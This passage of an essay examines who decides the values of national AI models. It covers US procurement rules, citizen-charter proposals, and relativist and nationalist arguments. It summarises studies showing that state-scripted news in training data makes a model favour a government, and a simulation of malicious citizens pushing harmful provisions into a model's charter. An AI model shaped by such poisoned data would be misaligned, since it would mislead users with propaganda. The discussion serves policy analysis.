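Officials have since softened the requirement at several points. In December 2025, the president's budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the ban on ideological dogmas but leaves out the words about DEI. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a technical description of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their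 purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the guidance bans no particular model and mostly requires disclosure. However, an agency can end a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

Vought also lets agencies ask for more information, including whether any training took place outside the United States and whether the seller changed the model to comply with another government's rules. An American company that adjusted its model to satisfy European regulators might have to explain the change to federal agencies. It could avoid this by keeping separate European and American versions.

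The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft again named diversity, equity and inclusion as a forbidden dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, so a company that tested its models for bias against minorities might see those tests treated as ideology. An industry association that represents Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM called the rules too vague to apply. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft that summer, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

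The final clause, which was published at the end of September and took effect on 19 October 2026, is much weaker. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the ban on partisan judgments is gone, along with most mentions of unbiased AI principles. Sellers must make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and their models must acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

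Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could call a view ideological and refuse to work with companies whose models express it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still saw a risk of political pressure on sellers, but a smaller one than in the earlier drafts.

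The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original text. Harper reports that on 20 October 2026 it sent its purchasing officers sample contract language for applying the principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. The officers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

#### Are Europe and the United States moving apart?

These rules are evidence that the American government's view of neutrality has moved away from the one common in Europe, and that the government will use its buying power to promote its own view. If companies build one model for all customers, Europeans could get answers shaped partly by American federal contracts. The shared-values argument depends on American models continuing to suit Europeans, which no European government can guarantee.

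The history of the GSA clause also gives some support to the view that the differences would be small. Companies with customers across the political spectrum resisted a rule that would have made them take sides, and the government settled mostly for accuracy, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. A ministry in Paris or Rome could put those words in its own contracts. An order by one president is poor evidence of what Americans think, and his successor could withdraw it.

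The order divides the United States from Europe on some questions but not on all. France, Germany and Italy all set a minimum share of women on the boards of certain large companies, so a model that defended such quotas without being asked could sound reasonable in Berlin but ideological to an official in Washington. On race, the US government has moved closer to the French position. French law has long rejected the racial statistics on which many American diversity programmes depend. The order criticises the concept of systemic racism, and Biasoni complained about finding the same idea in the answers of Mistral's assistant.

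## Who may decide what a nation's model should value?

An American president tried to decide by order which values his government's AI models may express. A European government that wants national values in a model also needs someone to choose them, and that choice can't be left to opinion surveys. Two thirds of Italians want employers to put nationals before immigrants when jobs are scarce. Suppose an employer in Milan asks an Italian model which of two equally good applicants to hire, an Italian or a Moroccan who has lived in the city legally for years. If the model followed majority opinion and recommended the Italian, it would be recommending something Italian law prohibits.

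The reasoning would have a gap even if the law allowed it. The employer wants to know what to do, but the survey only measures what Italians believe. Using it to advise the employer assumes that an Italian model should recommend whatever most Italians think is right, which no survey can show.

### Could something be right in Italy and wrong in France?

Meta-ethical relativism seems to fill the gap. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines it as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. If the doctrine is correct, "surrogacy is wrong" could be true for Italians and false for Californians. A universalist replies that if the circumstances are the same, at most one group is right.

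The philosopher Gilbert Harman traced moral requirements to tacit agreements that people reach by bargaining. He thought this explained why most people consider the duty not to harm others stronger than the duty to help them. In his account, everyone gains from a ban on harm, but the rich would lose from a strong duty to help, so they never agreed to one. A follower of Harman would want an Italian model to express the terms Italians have actually reached. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* points out that if a few powerful people dictated those terms, the terms may have been prudent for others to accept yet have no moral authority.

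David Wong's theory, pluralistic relativism, holds that a morality has to help people cooperate and live well, which rules out many possible moralities but leaves more than one. Those that remain often share the same values but rank them differently. The French and German rules on teachers' headscarves fit this description well. For Wong, a French model and a German one could disagree about the headscarf without either being mistaken.

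A universalist would ask which ranking is better justified. If the German judges were right about the hijacked airliner, they were right about French passengers too, and a French model that decided by counting lives would give bad advice. But universalists can allow some national differences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks there is one correct account of the human good, yet accepts that a virtue such as generosity may have more than one correct form, depending on a community's practices.

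Relativists and universalists therefore disagree less about national models than one might expect, and neither has to treat a poll as decisive. Relativists usually judge an action by a society's fundamental standards, which its members can misapply. If equal treatment is one of Italy's fundamental standards, as its employment law suggests, a relativist can say that two thirds of Italians are wrong about hiring.

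A relativist must also specify which group's standards count. An Italian Catholic belongs to a country that permits abortion and a church that condemns it. A developer who makes the model answer her by her country's standards has already decided that her nationality matters more than her religion.

### Four possible authorities

Someone has to write a model's charter or pick its example answers. They could follow majority opinion, the constitution, a body of citizens or their own judgment. Three imaginary residents of Italy help show how these options differ: a Muslim nurse in Milan, a German-speaking farmer in South Tyrol, and a shopkeeper in Rome who thinks employers should ignore nationality.

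#### Majority opinion

The best argument for following the majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 51% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 74% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. But if each voter has a 49% chance, the majority will be right about 26% of the time, and this figure falls as voters are added.

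Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, see several problems with applying this theorem to AI. Voters influence one another, the theorem would also apply to a group of experts, and it assumes that moral questions have right answers. Many people favour voting on a model's values because they doubt that anyone can know the right answers, or that there are any.

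Majority opinion serves all three Italians badly. A model that followed it could advise an employer against hiring the nurse if she is an immigrant. German speakers in South Tyrol make up about half a percent of Italy's population, so the farmer's views barely affect a national average, even on how South Tyrol should divide its public jobs. The shopkeeper holds a minority view, which a model following the majority would reject by definition. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a model that resists a widely held prejudice could be accused of failing to represent human values.

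A developer could instead make the model reproduce the division of opinion by having it recommend the Italian applicant in two thirds of its answers. That would represent the shopkeeper, but the advice an employer received would depend on chance.

#### The constitution

A constitution is harder to change than public opinion and usually protects minorities. Italy's guarantees equality regardless of language and religion, and requires the state to protect linguistic minorities. The farmer therefore does much better than under majority rule. The nurse also gains, though less. All faiths are equally free, but the constitution gives the Catholic Church an article of its own and leaves the state's relations with other faiths to individual agreements. The state has signed agreements with Jews, Buddhists and Hindus, among others, but not with Muslims.

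The shopkeeper's right to disagree is protected, but that doesn't settle what the model should say about hiring. The law supports him in this case, but the constitution doesn't address most questions people ask, such as how strictly to treat a teenager. It mainly regulates what the state may do to people rather than what an assistant should advise them. Somebody would have to extend its principles to new cases, and that person would hold much of the real authority.

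#### A body of citizens

A country could also bring citizens together to write the charter. Beltoft and colleagues, who use Denmark as their example, propose a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens that would keep revising it. Anyone could suggest a provision or challenge one. The committee would then mark each provision in one of three ways:

- **Settled**: discussion has produced agreement.
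- **Contested**: people still disagree after an informed discussion. The charter gives a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing.
- **Underdetermined**: the charter deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate under conflicting laws.

The same committee would draft both the majority and minority texts, since a separate group might write the minority text badly. On a contested provision, a model could present both views, use the majority text unless an organisation chooses the minority one, or pass the question to a person.

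This procedure would suit the nurse, because Muslims could have a minority text on, say, religious dress at work. It might suit the farmer too, but a random draw of 50 Italians would include no German speaker from South Tyrol about three times in four, so the committee would need reserved seats or regional hearings. Beltoft and colleagues would grant contested status only to disagreements that belong to a constituency rather than to individuals. Enough Italians share the shopkeeper's view of hiring to form a constituency, but someone with an unusual moral conviction would get no minority text.

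Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. In one attack, malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of citizens were malicious. In another attack, malicious citizens flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. The procedure met the same standard with up to 80% of citizens malicious, but the backlog kept many good proposals out. Even when everyone was honest, only 77% of harmless proposals made it into the charter, because the committee could handle at most 20 items per round.

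The result depends heavily on the developers, who are never malicious in the simulation. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, a committee with 75% developers adopted almost no harmful provisions, while one with 25% developers typically adopted almost only harmful ones. The charter was therefore safest when developers could outvote the public, which won't reassure anyone who distrusts developers. The simulation also labels every provision harmful or harmless in advance, but people disagree about which provisions on headscarves or hiring are harmful.

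#### The developer

Developers already make most of these choices. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the scientists who wrote the Swiss charter did not want to be obliged to accept political input or to give up authority over their project. Citizens therefore have less control over Apertus than they may expect to have over a public water or electricity company. The advantage is that a minister can't easily rewrite the charter before an election.

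A thoughtful developer might treat the nurse, the farmer and the shopkeeper better than the majority would. But these three would have no right to that treatment, and if the developer changed its mind, they could only complain or switch models. Even Mensch denies that a company may set an ethical framework alone. It is far from clear that publicly employed scientists, despite their expertise in language models, know more than most people about how to live.

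Steingrüber and Baum examine whether a developer wrongs anyone by deciding a model's values alone. They find the charge of illegitimate coercion more promising than that of illegitimate authority, but it holds only if the model's values coerce users, the coercion is wrong, a democratic procedure could justify it, and expert judgment could not prevent it. A user who can easily switch to another model is hardly coerced. The charge is much stronger if every school or benefits office has to use the same model.

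They suggest combining experts and citizens, with safeguards against monopoly. For example, citizens could list the reasons that matter in a case, and experts could then add missing reasons or veto some. In Italy, the constitution could set limits that no vote may cross, a citizens' body could write the charter within those limits, and developers could publish how they applied it. None of the three Italians would then depend on a single authority's goodwill.

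### What happened when companies asked the public

The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with broad support into a charter and trained a model on it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles.

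The voters fell into two groups of opinion, and the organisers kept statements that both groups supported. Proposals to put the common good before individual liberty, or the reverse, lacked that shared support. A French or Italian charter made the same way might lose the principles meant to make it national.

OpenAI also funded experiments called Democratic Inputs to AI. In these experiments, public opinion shifted frequently, participants were unrepresentative, and views on polarising subjects were difficult to combine. By 2026, neither company had fully incorporated the results of its public deliberations into its models, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

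OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same answers by OpenAI's published rules, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

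This was consultation, since OpenAI kept the final decision. Beltoft and colleagues draw this distinction using the American planner Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation, which has consultation on a middle rung and shared or full control at the top. They warn of "participation washing", in which developers collect opinions and ignore them. The 2025 sample also couldn't have revealed national differences. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of fewer than 40 for each other country, and every participant had to read English.

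No procedure can begin with full democratic authority, because somebody has to choose the participants, the questions and the voting rule before anyone has voted. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster described this problem for national constitutions. A country that wants a charter could reduce the problem by having parliament set the rules openly.

### The case for a national model

#### Liberal nationalism

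The British philosopher David Miller and the Israeli philosopher Yael Tamir give perhaps the best reasons for wanting a national model. In *Nation and nationalism*, Miller (2017) contrasts authoritarian nationalism, which allows a state to impose a culture by force, with liberal nationalism, which defends people's right to form political communities with those they identify with and to protect a common culture.

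Liberal nationalists argue that democracy needs trust between people who hold different values, and that a shared national identity helps to create that trust. Someone in Turin may pay taxes for a hospital in Palermo more willingly if she thinks of its patients as fellow Italians. Schools and newspapers have long passed on the stories and references behind this shared identity. If pupils now learn partly from a language model, a country has some reason to care whether the model passes them on too.

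The evidence that national identity increases trust or support for the welfare state is mixed, according to Miller's own entry, *Nationalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A good foreign model could also supply many of the stories and references, because these are knowledge about the nation. The argument supports a separate model only if citizens also need to get shared judgments from it.

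National values can also conflict with accuracy. Miller defends "partial myths", stories about real events that nations embellish because they unite people. Mistral's example of Clément Ader comes close to one. French families may enjoy telling children that a Frenchman invented aviation, but a pupil who asks a model who flew first needs to hear about the dispute.

#### Cultural self-determination

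Another argument starts from people's interest in living by their own culture and passing it on. *Comments on National Self-Determination* explains that, for Tamir, national self-determination means a group managing its communal life by its own outlook, whether or not it rules a territory. On this view, Ladin speakers in the Alps have as good a claim to a model as Italians do.

States do not always welcome that conclusion. Kayser-Bril suggests that Spain's spending on Catalan, Basque and Galician may also serve to outdo regional governments that want independence. Some Roma fear that a model fluent in Romani would help the police eavesdrop on them. A minority may care much more about controlling a model in its language than about having one.

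The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz also defend self-determination on practical grounds, because outsiders easily misunderstand what a group wants or strike the wrong balance between its priorities. An American team might know Italian family law perfectly and still misjudge what Italians think adult children owe their parents. Margalit and Raz also consider self-government valuable in itself, because belonging to a nation matters to people and they should be able to express that membership politically. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, objects that a citizen who takes part in a democratic decision does not govern himself, since the majority governs him. The Roman shopkeeper would have the same complaint about a model meant to represent Italians.

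### Constitutional patriotism and overlapping consensus

Critics of nationalism worry that a national culture always suits some citizens better than others. A model that spoke of "our Christian heritage" would treat a non-Christian nurse in Milan as a guest in her own country, even if she had every legal right. Liberal nationalists reply that national identity can change as minorities add to it. A model would then need regular revision, because otherwise it would keep reflecting the national identity as it was when the model was trained.

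The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that citizens give their loyalty to the principles of a democratic constitution rather than to a culture. The nurse can share this constitutional patriotism without sharing anyone's ancestry or religion. Bernard Yack, an American political theorist, replies that purely political nations are a myth. Miller argues that such citizens would have no reason to resist absorption by another state with the same principles. A similar objection applies to AI, since France, Germany and Italy could share one model if it were committed only to the principles of liberal democracy.

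Habermas's answer is that each country interprets the common principles in light of its own history. Germany's strict ruling on the hijacked airliner is a good example, because German courts developed their idea of dignity after the Nazi state had treated millions of people as disposable. Constitutional patriotism can therefore justify a distinctly German model on some questions, but it gives no reason to add German views on obedience in children.

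The American philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people who will go on disagreeing about how to live can still agree on rules for their common institutions, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, while an atheist might support it because the state should not interfere with belief.

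Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could fairly accept, rather than to find the true morality and build it in. He sees some appeal in aligning a model with the principles of justice its own society endorses, but gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some societies endorse oppressive practices, even decent groups come into conflict when each follows its own morality, and AI may be too global a technology to divide by country. He therefore looks to human rights for minimum standards that would apply worldwide.

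The last of his reasons has weakened since 2020, because companies now offer governments local versions of their models, though the first two still apply. But Gabriel also recognises that rights against violence and interference have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support. An overlapping consensus would rule out a model that humiliated the nurse. It would not settle whether a French model should defend the headscarf ban, so it would probably have to allow either answer or require the model to set out both.

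Gabriel considers another of Rawls's ideas, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the nurse, the farmer or the shopkeeper would be unlikely to choose a model that always favoured the majority. They might well accept one that gave a national view on a few public questions, labelled it as national and explained the alternatives.

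### Could a government use a national model for propaganda?

A government that can shape a model to protect its country's culture could also use that power to promote itself. A minister could have developers add example answers that praise a reform, or change the charter's wording on immigration, and pupils would probably never notice.

Governments already influence models they don't own. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined a large public collection of Chinese web text and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites from the training text would leave most of the matching documents in.

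To test the effect of state media, researchers further pretrained Meta's small Llama 2 model on news that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news had a weaker effect. The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, commercial models described the government more favourably in that country's language. This comparison shows only a correlation, but the Chinese experiment makes a causal link plausible.

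*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found a similar pattern in the news that models cite. When researchers asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% for the same outlets when they asked in English.

Text from a country can be a poor guide to what its people think. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model filtered Russian text on certain subjects. Russian law punishes public disagreement with the state's position on gay rights, so most of what remains online expresses that position. The filtering is reasonable, but it means the developers decided which Russian opinions had been expressed freely enough to include.

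France, Germany and Italy have a much freer press than Russia or China, so the main danger is what a future government might do. Public broadcasting offers a precedent for limiting state influence. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national broadcaster. A similar council could supervise a national model, with every change to the model's charter and training data made public so that outsiders could compare versions from before and after an election.

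### One model that adapts to everyone

A country could avoid much of this argument by using one large model that adapts to each country or user. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can build the most advanced models, and that the others need to adapt the best available ones. Adapting a model saves considerable money. By Sanders and Schneier's figures, the computing for the first Apertus cost $36 million to $100 million. Singapore's public programme once trained its own models but now mostly adapts models from Google and Alibaba.

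Adapting to the user also respects dissenters in a way no national model can. The nurse could ask for advice consistent with Islam, and the shopkeeper would not have to hear the majority's view of hiring. No majority would have to decide the right answer for all Italians. If the model adapted to the country, all three would again get the values of an average or official Italian. Where steering works badly, the user might get a stereotype.

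The first drawback is flattery, because a model that learns its users' values and repeats them can make people more certain without giving them better reasons. Gabriel's criticism of preferences also applies here, since he cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities often learn to want little. If a woman has always heard that her brother's education matters more than hers, a model perfectly adapted to her values might help her plan her life around that belief.

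Adaptation could also divide citizens into groups that hear different arguments. If two neighbours ask about a referendum, and each receives only arguments that suit their existing views, they may not understand why the other voted differently. Newspapers with political leanings have a similar effect, but readers can buy a rival paper much more easily than they can see the answer a model gave someone else. Developers could limit the damage by adapting personal advice while giving everyone the same account of public questions, though people would disagree about which questions are public. The model would also need to know or guess the nurse's religion, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

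An adaptable model doesn't remove the danger of propaganda either. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version there, with notices when local law restricted an answer. Such notices are better than silent censorship, but the global version would not offset any political slant in the answers officials get from the government's version.

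Someone also has to decide how far a model may adapt, and for OpenAI's models that is OpenAI, an American company. According to its statement of security principles, its programme for other countries aims to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. Most Europeans would want its red line against persecution, but Italians have no vote on any it adds later. Running an open-weight model on Italian machines would reduce this dependence, and Italians would then have to decide for themselves how far the model may adapt to a user who wants it to agree that women should obey their husbands.
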